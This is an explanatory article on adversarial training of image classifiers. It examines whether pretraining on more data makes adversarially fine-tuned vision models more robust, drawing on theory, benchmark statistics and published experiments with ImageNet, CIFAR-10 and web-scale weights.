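# Does pretraining on more data make adversarially fine-tuned vision models more robust?

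## Adversarial fine-tuning and the ways more data can enter it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "deer" or "truck". Modern classifiers label ordinary photographs well, but most can be made to give a wrong answer by changing each pixel very slightly, often too slightly for a viewer to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from pictures altered in this way. Adversarial training is slow, so practitioners often start with a network that has already been trained on other images. That earlier phase is called pretraining, and the adversarial training that follows on the dataset of interest is called adversarial fine-tuning. The question is whether pretraining on more images makes the final classifier more robust to these alterations.

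The benefit of more data depends mostly on whether training includes adversarially altered versions of the added images. When it does, adding images has raised robustness at scales from half a million images to more than a billion. When the added images are used only in unaltered form, the case for a larger dataset is much weaker. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found no additional benefit from replacing starting weights learned from about a million images with weights learned from about 13 million. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained networks, reports that convolutional networks (which scan an image with small local filters) often did best after ordinary labelled pretraining on large datasets, at least when the fine-tuning dataset was small.

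### The attack and the objective

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where x is an image it gets right and δ is a small perturbation. The threat model specifies what counts as small, using a norm to measure the size of δ and a radius ε to limit it. Most work uses the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value independently by up to four steps. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, which is why changes this small can together produce a wrong label. Other work uses the l2 norm (the Euclidean length of δ) or the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

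Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep that loss low.

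Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack computes how the loss changes with each colour value and moves every value a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y)) )

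The symbol Π stands for pulling values back within the limit. With a limit of four, a colour value of 120 can vary only between 116 and 124. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that any gradient-based attack could reach, though later attacks have somewhat weakened this conjecture.

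### One step of adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with the pretrained weights and a new final layer, since the new dataset has its own classes. The training program draws a batch of images and runs PGD on each one against the current network. It then computes the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images. This loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The program works out how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts them to lower it. It runs PGD again for the next batch because the weights have changed and the old perturbations are no longer the most harmful ones.

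Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives ten steps as the usual number, which makes robust fine-tuning take about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments on larger datasets use fewer steps, and Singh and colleagues mostly used two. Linear probing takes less computation than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, because it updates only the final layer and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

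Some recipes replace the cross-entropy on perturbed images with another loss, TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong before anyone touches them, and boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation carries them across. Their toy example shows how the two can conflict. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with the correct label switching back and forth in bands of width ε. A classifier that follows the bands makes no natural errors, yet an attacker can always push an input into the neighbouring band, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attacked or not. In the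 form used for neural networks, the TRADES loss is

cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and KL measures how far the probabilities for the perturbed image x′ have drifted from those for the original. A larger β buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images. The second term contains no label y, so an image without a label can enter it too.

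### Three routes for more data

The most common route is standard pretraining. Someone trains a network on unperturbed images, using labels, captions or a self-supervised task that needs neither, and adversarial fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights. Such weights are free to download, so whoever does the fine-tuning doesn't have to pretrain a network themselves. When Singh and colleagues started a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from ordinary ImageNet weights instead of random ones, its accuracy under attack rose from 37.1% to 41.6%. The pretraining and the robust training used the same images, so the 4.5-point gain came from a better starting point rather than extra data. A gain from pretraining therefore doesn't by itself show that pretraining on more data helps.

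Adversarial pretraining perturbs the images during pretraining as well. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained a network on adversarially perturbed images from a lower-resolution copy of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on perturbed images from a smaller dataset for five epochs (passes through the dataset). They state that pretraining without an adversary did not give substantial robustness in their setting, but they report no figures for that comparison. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, the largest such effort, Wang, Li and colleagues used more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack.

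The remaining route skips the separate phase and adds extra images to the robust training itself. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images to the small CIFAR-10 dataset by self-training. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images labels the extra ones, and the robust training then uses both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows how to apply this to TRADES. For an extra image, the ordinary classifier's prediction replaces the missing label in the first term of the loss. The penalty for a labelled image compares the network's probabilities for the perturbed version with its probabilities for the original, but for an extra image the comparison is with the ordinary classifier's probabilities for the original.

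Carmon and colleagues beat the best earlier robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a 4% gain from uncurated images from the same source. It also finds that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given. Both papers measure their gains against the best earlier published results, however, so changes in method may account for part of the gains.

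Adversarial pretraining and adding images to robust training are more like each other than like standard pretraining, because both run the attack on every added image, which takes extra compute. They differ mainly in whether the model trains on the extra images before the target dataset or alongside it.

### How large the datasets are

Five collections account for most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Training images | What comes with each image |
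|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | one of 10 classes |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | one of 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-21K | about 13 million | one of about 19,000 classes |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | a caption from the web |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.3 billion | a caption from the web |

The number of images grows by a factor of about 26,000 from top to bottom, but the datasets also differ in other ways. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet-21K contains ImageNet-1K, so moving to it adds images and classes without removing any. The two web collections have no class labels, so Wang and colleagues trained the network to make its output for a perturbed image match a numerical encoding of the image's caption. DataComp-1B was filtered from 12.8 billion candidates, and its quality may matter as much as its size.

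The number of samples seen in pretraining counts repeats, unlike the number of distinct images. Wang and colleagues' default pretraining schedule on ImageNet-1K processes 256 million samples, or 200 passes through the dataset. The same number of samples would make about 20 passes through ImageNet-21K and only a fifth of a pass through DataComp-1B. Enlarging the dataset while keeping the number of passes fixed therefore also makes training much longer.

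### When two robust accuracies are comparable

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst allowed perturbation. Researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. The measured figure can be far too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The standard test lowered that to 18.5%, and a simple attack aimed at the defence's weakness lowered it to 7.4%.

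That standard test is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search, which needs no gradients. The variety guards against known failures of plain PGD. For instance, if a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow, so the network looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

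Many papers nevertheless use an attack that needs less compute for their internal comparisons. Wang and colleagues use PGD-20, which takes 20 steps, and keep AutoAttack for comparisons with other groups. According to Singh and colleagues, the result from one such substitute differs from the full AutoAttack result by roughly 1–2%. This difference matters because the effects of pretraining data are often no larger.

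The radius matters far more. One ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues classifies 75.9% of clean images correctly, 66.9% under attack at ε = 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 normally use 8/255 and papers on ImageNet 4/255, so their figures cannot be compared directly, and the tasks are also different. Resolution has a smaller and less predictable effect. At 4/255 the same network scored 53.0% on test images of 192 pixels a side and 57.3% at 256, even though more pixels give the attacker more values to change. At 8/255 higher resolution eventually reduced accuracy, which was 30.4% at the training size of 224 pixels and 27.9% at 320.

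RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, fixes the attack and the radius but lets each model keep its own resolution. It also marks entries that used extra data, which its maintainers regard as a clear advantage. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard lists only robust models, with no ordinary ones for reference. Clean accuracy is still worth checking, because robust accuracy can never exceed it and data that only improves ordinary recognition may raise both.

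### How much of a difference is noise

Because AutoAttack is slow, RobustBench tests ImageNet models on a fixed random selection of 5,000 images. A model with a robust accuracy of 50% then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0071

or about 0.7 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 points either way. For two models tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 1 point, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be luck.

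Models on the leaderboard are all tested on the same 5,000 images, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Only the images on which two models disagree, with one right and the other wrong, affect the difference in their accuracy. If two models of similar accuracy disagree on one image in ten, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1 / 5,000), or 0.45 percentage points. Papers seldom report the disagreement rate, so readers usually can't calculate this error and have to treat gaps of a point or less with suspicion.

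The computation also adds noise. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models and found negligible standard deviations, below 0.02 points. Different versions of the software libraries changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16%. Both checks used networks that were already trained. Retraining a network from a different random seed would give different weights and a somewhat different robust accuracy, adding variation beyond the sampling error.

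### What a fair test holds fixed

To learn what the amount of pretraining data does, an experimenter has to change that and keep the rest the same:

- the architecture, including its size
- the number of samples seen
- the robust training recipe, from the loss and the attack steps to augmentation and length
- the image resolution, in training and in testing
- the attack and radius used for the final measurement

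Each of these choices can affect the result. Singh and colleagues got 50.2% from a ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters, while an older design with 104 million had reached 48.9%. In another of their comparisons, heavier augmentation (random distortion and mixing of the training images) added 4.9 points with no new data, and lengthening the training from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.1 more. Training against two attack steps instead of one added 1.1 points. A paper that switches to a larger pretraining set and modernises its recipe at the same time can therefore report a large gain even if the extra data contributed nothing.

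Keeping the number of samples seen fixed is the condition that most often conflicts with practice, since people use huge datasets partly to train for longer without repeating images. Wang and colleagues did keep it fixed in one pair of runs, which used the same network and schedule on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K. The model trained on the larger set scored 1.4 points higher under PGD-20. Their runs on web data, including the one with a billion images, change both the dataset and the length of training.

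## What theory predicts about data and robust accuracy

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. Such a gap usually points to too little training data, so they asked how many examples robust classification needs in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

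### Two overlapping clouds of points

In their model an image is a list x of d numbers, and it belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Each class forms a cloud of points around its own centre:

x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here θ* and −θ* are the centres of the positive and negative classes, and g is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. The length of θ* is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), which is well above 1 when d is large. The d coordinates together therefore carry a great deal of information about the class, even though each one carries little.

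The learner has to estimate the centres from n labelled examples. It flips the sign of the negative examples and takes the average, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A new point x then gets the label sign(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Schmidt and colleagues proved the following:

- One example is enough for an error of at most 1% on clean points.
- Under l∞ perturbations of radius ε, for ε up to 1/4, a number of examples of order ε²√d is enough for an error of at most 1%.
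- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm of any kind does meaningfully better than guessing under attack.

A numerical example shows why robust accuracy can require more data than standard accuracy. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. After one training example, the score y⟨w, x⟩ of a new point averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The score is almost always positive, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker can shift every coordinate of the point by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w, or about 40,700ε. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, and accuracy drops to slightly under half. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in w. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier is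 right more than 99% of the time under attack.

The noise in w does little harm on clean points because it is unrelated to the noise in the new point, so their products mostly cancel across coordinates. The products of w with an attacker's changes don't cancel, because the attacker chooses the sign of every change to match w, including its noise. The useful part of each coordinate of w has size 1 and the noise σ/√n. To withstand the attack, the learner must reduce the noise to roughly 1/ε, which takes about ε²σ² examples. Since σ² is of order √d, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d.

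The lower bound holds for every algorithm because the attacker can hide the difference between the classes. With few examples, noise dominates the data, so even the best estimate of θ* has small coordinates. If every coordinate is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive points and add it to negative ones. Given only the training examples, both classes then have the same centre, and no classifier can separate them.

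### From the model to real image sizes

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. At 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so the gap between clean and robust learning would be seven times as wide for ImageNet-sized images as for CIFAR-sized ones.

The factors of 55 and 388 describe an order of growth and can't forecast how many images a network needs. The lower bound divides them by log d, which leaves about 7 and 33, and then multiplies by ε² and a constant. In the version that Carmon and colleagues state, the constant is 1/8. With n₀ = 1 and ε close to 1/2, the top of their range, the guaranteed minimum for a 224-pixel image is about one example, so the bound guarantees no gap. A radius such as 4/255 can't be substituted for ε, because ε in the model is relative to the size of the class centres.

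Their version also allows a harder clean task, which takes n₀ examples to learn instead of one. Robust learning then takes about n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) examples, which is substantially more than clean learning only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. For CIFAR-sized images at ε = 1/2, n₀ must be far below 192. Real classifiers usually train on many more images than that.

The theory's general direction holds on real images. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The networks needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

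But the size of the gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, like a black-and-white picture. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and it is also enough for robust accuracy if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

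*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the guarantee must cover every possible data distribution. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness can require more data, because they chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is very easy. A guarantee for all distributions must also cover those on which ordinary learning is already hard.

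A larger training set can also widen the gap in generalization between a robust model and an ordinary one, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues that *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) recounts.

### Closing the gap without labels

Carmon and colleagues showed that most of the additional examples in the Gaussian model don't need labels. They applied self-training to the averaging classifier. This method builds a first classifier from the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to assign labels (known as pseudo-labels) to a large unlabelled set, and then averages that set to get the final classifier. The first classifier can be wrong on as many as a third of new points.

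The wrong labels do little damage because a linear classifier depends only on the direction of the average. A correctly labelled point contributes θ* to the average and a wrongly labelled one contributes −θ*, so if a third of the labels are wrong, the average still contains θ* at one third of its length. Adding more unlabelled points shrinks the noise until the direction is accurate enough to withstand the attack. The theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labels and 288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled points. The corresponding guarantee with labels for every point has 4 in place of 288, so missing labels increase the number of points needed by a constant factor that does not grow with d.

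*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reaches the same conclusion in a simple statistical setting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason. They split the expected error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under perturbation. Only the accuracy part involves the correct labels.

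The unlabelled points have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues considered a set in which only a fraction α of the points come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise. The total number needed then grows by a factor of 1/α², so if half the points are relevant, the learner needs four times as many.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by adding images to CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images. Most of that larger collection, which came from web image searches, shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore removed near-copies of test images, trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes, and kept the 50,000 images it scored highest for each class. An ordinary network with 96.0% clean accuracy gave these images pseudo-labels. They then trained the final network on the 500,000 selected images and CIFAR-10's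 50,000 training images, using the TRADES loss at ε = 8/255. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy under several attacks, mostly forms of PGD.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57.4% | 87.1% |
| TRADES with 500,000 extra images | 62.5% | 89.7% |
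| Ordinary training with the same extra images | 0% | 96.4% |

The 55.4% comes from a model that Zhang and colleagues had published. Carmon and colleagues got 54.1% when they repeated that recipe in their own network, but only 50.8% with their own training settings and no additional images. Therefore, neither the network nor the settings explain the 7-point gain. The comparison with adversarial pretraining is less controlled, because both the outside data and the training method differ.

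In the Gaussian model, enough clean data makes the averaging classifier robust, even though it never trains on a perturbed point. In a real network, ordinary training with half a million more clean images raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points but left robust accuracy at zero. The model explains why robustness requires more examples, but it omits the difference between training on perturbed and unperturbed images, which is the main difference between the kinds of pretraining.

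In further runs, a random 100,000 of the additional images gave about half the gain of the full set. With only 40,000, the network did worse than with none, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit so small a set. Carmon and colleagues thought the benefit probably levelled off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, but they hadn't tuned each run and warned against extrapolating. The images' relevance mattered, much as the theory suggests. Replacing all the selected images with random ones from the collection removed almost the whole gain, but a set with 80% selected images did nearly as well as the original.

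SVHN's additional images come with labels, so hiding those labels shows how much their absence lowers robust accuracy. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

### Robustness of a fixed representation

None of the theorems so far covers a network that learns from one dataset and then moves to another. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, analysed the simplest such case, linear probing. They write the classifier as f(x) = W g(x). Here g is the pretrained network without its last layer, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), and W holds the weights of the new final layer. Their adversarial sensitivity score S measures how far an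 attacker can move the representation:

S = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ]

The score limits how much an attack can raise the classifier's loss:

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ C · L(W) · S

The constant C limits how fast the loss can change as the network's outputs change, and equals 2 for cross-entropy. L(W) measures the size of the final layer's weights. In the proof, the attack moves the representation by some distance, the network's outputs change by at most L(W) times that distance, and the loss changes by at most C times the change in outputs.

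The bound assumes a linear final layer on a fixed representation g and a loss with limited slope. It extends from a sample of n images to all images from the same source if the images are independent draws and the loss has a maximum. This adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The bound assumes nothing about how g was pretrained or on how many images, so a larger pretraining set can help only by changing g or the weights fitted on top of it.

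A small S guarantees that an attack adds little loss, but a classifier with a large S may still be robust. For a linear probe on CIFAR-10 over a network robustly trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the upper bound on the increase in loss was about 8.6, while the measured increase was 0.74. A small S also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that gives every image the same representation has an S of zero but can't tell the images apart.

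The score must also be small on the images of the new task. For a robust ImageNet network, Nern and colleagues found a score of 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, and 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Linear probes had similar clean accuracy on the last two, about 91% and 92%, but under attack at ε = 1/255, accuracy was 85.3% on the landscapes and buildings and 16% on CIFAR-10.

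Another of their experiments held the pretraining images fixed and varied only the training. On dSprites, a set of 737,280 computer-drawn shapes, a small network scored 2.29 after adversarial pretraining, 23.80 after standard pretraining and 29.25 with random weights, where a lower score means a more stable representation. Standard pretraining made the representation only slightly more stable than random weights did, and under an l2 attack it made it less stable. Comparisons between networks are approximate because the score depends on the scale of the representation, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to scale alone.

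Full fine-tuning changes g, so a score measured beforehand no longer limits the final loss. When Nern and colleagues used full fine-tuning on clean images instead of a linear probe, the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.2% to 3.9%, while the ImageNet network's rose from 15.8% to 38.4%. The initial scores did not predict these results.

### What follows for the three routes

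The Gaussian results apply most directly to images added during robust training. More images should raise robust accuracy, with or without labels, as long as they resemble the target dataset. The same applies to generated images if they are realistic enough. Relevance can matter more than quantity, since by the 1/α² rule a collection in which one image in ten is relevant has to be 100 times as large as a fully relevant one to help as much.

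Those theorems don't cover adversarial pretraining on a different dataset, which often has different classes. For a linear probe, the bound from Nern and colleagues predicts that this pretraining helps if the representation also stays stable on the target images. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified transformer that can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. After adversarial pretraining on a family of Gaussian tasks, a deep enough model approaches the lowest possible robust error on every task in the family, including new ones. Standard pretraining doesn't achieve this even with unlimited data.

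That result is unfavourable to standard pretraining, but it does not account for the adversarial fine-tuning that normally follows, which can supply the missing stability. Schmidt and colleagues remark that an algorithm with prior information about θ* could escape their lower bound. They had in mind information built into a network's design, but pretrained weights could plausibly serve the same purpose, because a network that already has useful visual features has less to learn from perturbed images. The 4.5 points that Singh and colleagues gained from ordinary ImageNet weights fit this explanation. But the explanation does not specify how much more of that information a larger pretraining set would supply, so it cannot predict whether 13 million images should work better than one million.

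## Experiments that change only the starting weights

Running the same adversarial training from different starting weights tests the effect of pretraining directly. Singh and colleagues did this on ImageNet. Ordinary ImageNet-1K weights led to a much more robust network than random weights did, but weights from ImageNet-21K, a dataset ten times larger, gave no measurable further improvement. Later experiments with weights learned from about two billion web images at first showed no benefit either. However, when another group changed how fine-tuning introduces the perturbations, web-trained weights led to much more robust networks than the other starting weights on several datasets.

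### Random weights against ImageNet weights

Every run in the first comparison lasted 50 epochs, used two attack steps at ε = 4/255 and augmented the training images only by random cropping. The comparison covered three networks. ConvNeXt-T is the small convolutional network from the earlier examples. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which divides an image into 16 × 16 pixel patches and relates every patch to every other. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S divides the image the same way but processes the patches with convolutions. Singh and colleagues also built a version of each network that replaces the initial division into patches with a convolutional stem, which consists of a few small convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images.

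| Network | From random weights | From ImageNet-1K weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 8.3 |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 7.3 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 9.9 |

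Even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard error for two separate samples of 5,000 images, so sampling error can't explain these results.

Part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under attack. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.4%, while that share rose only from 58% to 60%, so higher clean accuracy accounts for about 3 points of its 4.5-point gain in robust accuracy. For ViT-S with a convolutional stem, clean accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.2% and the share rose from 55% to 62%, so each accounts for roughly half of the gain.

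The pretrained networks had also trained for longer in total. Two attack steps and one weight update take three passes through the network per image, so 50 epochs of adversarial training take 150 passes, not counting pretraining. Nobody had published weights for the versions with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues first trained those on clean images for 100 epochs, which added 100 passes. They don't report a run from random weights with a correspondingly longer schedule, which might have closed some of the gap.

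### Why ordinary weights help

Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to easier optimisation. Adversarial training on ImageNet is so difficult that some runs fail completely. A network with ordinary pretrained weights has no useful robustness at the start, but its loss on clean images is already low, which helps considerably early in training. The differences between architectures fit this explanation. The two patch-based designs, which are known to be harder to train, gained 7 to 10 points, while ConvNeXt-T gained about 4.5.

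The easier start also makes heavy augmentation usable. It is standard in ordinary training but had caused trouble in adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the usual recipe largely carried over to a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, but worked poorly for XCiT-S, a kind of vision transformer. It warns that this could give the false impression that transformers are unsuited to adversarial training. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. When they started from pretrained weights, they could use it from the first epoch, and the ConvNeXt-T gained the 4.9 points mentioned earlier.

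The transformers needed longer training. Heavy augmentation changed ViT-S by only 0.1 points over 50 epochs, but extending the training to 300 epochs then added 4.8. Pretraining isn't the only way to make heavy augmentation work. An earlier group made it work with the larger ViT-B by training for 300 epochs, which allowed them to raise the learning rate more slowly. Raising the learning rate slowly can have a similar effect to pretraining, which supports the view that the benefit of pretraining lies in optimisation.

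If pretraining helps only by making the start of adversarial fine-tuning easier, a larger pretraining dataset should help only to the extent that it makes the start easier still. Pretraining on a million images may already provide most of that benefit.

### Ten times as many pretraining images

To test this, Singh and colleagues repeated three runs from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned, still on clean images, on ImageNet-1K. Compared with the same networks started from ImageNet-1K weights, the results were:

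| Network | Epochs of adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 46.7% | +0.2 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 49.6% | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.3% | −0.3 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K significantly raises accuracy on ImageNet-1K in ordinary training, so adversarial training seems to have erased most of the weights' initial advantage.

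The one gain and two losses are each smaller than the sampling error, so none is meaningful on its own. Their average is about −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to +1.0 if they are independent estimates of a single effect, each with a standard error of 1 point. That standard error is for separate test samples, but both starts were tested on the same 5,000 images, which makes each difference somewhat more precise. However, the three estimates are not fully independent, and the interval leaves out variation from retraining because each setting was run only once.

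That is enough to rule out an effect as large as that of pretraining itself. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points for the same enlargement in adversarial pretraining. A gain like that looks unlikely here, although they used a different network and attack. A true gain of half a point is still possible. For comparison, a third attack step added 0.7 points to Singh and colleagues' best small network and 0.14 to their best large one.

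Additional pretraining data also had little room to help in this experiment. The target dataset was ImageNet-1K, so the adversarial training already used 1.28 million labelled images. Before that, the ImageNet-21K weights had also gone through ordinary training on the same images, which would tend to make the two sets of starting weights more alike. Additional pretraining images ought to matter more when the target dataset is small.

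In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained vision transformers on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, starting from random, ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K weights. Pretraining on either ImageNet collection raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average, though the larger collection did slightly worse than the smaller one. They found a similar pattern on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, but there the smaller pretraining set already contained the target images. Singh and colleagues correctly cite the CIFAR-10 result as agreeing with theirs. However, Mo and colleagues present it only as a bar chart without error bars, so it is unclear whether the larger collection was worse or the two performed equally well.

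Their training curves show why pretraining helped so much. From random weights, ViT-B reached only about 30% accuracy under attack on its own training images. The theory of Schmidt and colleagues concerns networks that fit the training images under attack but do badly on new ones because they have too little data, whereas this network had not even fit the training images. Pretrained weights removed that obstacle, so a larger pretraining set could not help in the same way again.

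### Web-scale weights and robust weights

ImageNet-21K is still small next to the collections behind current general-purpose vision models. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, asked whether a much larger collection could take the place of adversarial pretraining, which costs far more compute per image. They compared three starting points for ViT-B:

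- ordinary weights from ImageNet-1K
- CLIP weights from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images
- weights from adversarial training on ImageNet-1K at ε = 4/255

CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. It uses no class labels or perturbed images.

From each set of starting weights, Hua and colleagues ran adversarial fine-tuning at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, which has photographs of 257 kinds of object and only 57 training images of each. They used six fine-tuning methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, and four that update a small number of weights along with the final layer. Of these four, adapters are small extra layers inserted into the network, and LoRA adds a compact correction to the attention weights. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds, and visual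 prompt tuning feeds extra trainable inputs into each attention layer. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, ImageNet-1K | Caltech256, CLIP | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Adapter | 29.1% | 28.5% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 46.5% |
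| LoRA | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
| Bias tuning | 31.2% | 32.1% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| Visual prompts | 31.4% | 24.9% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 46.8% |
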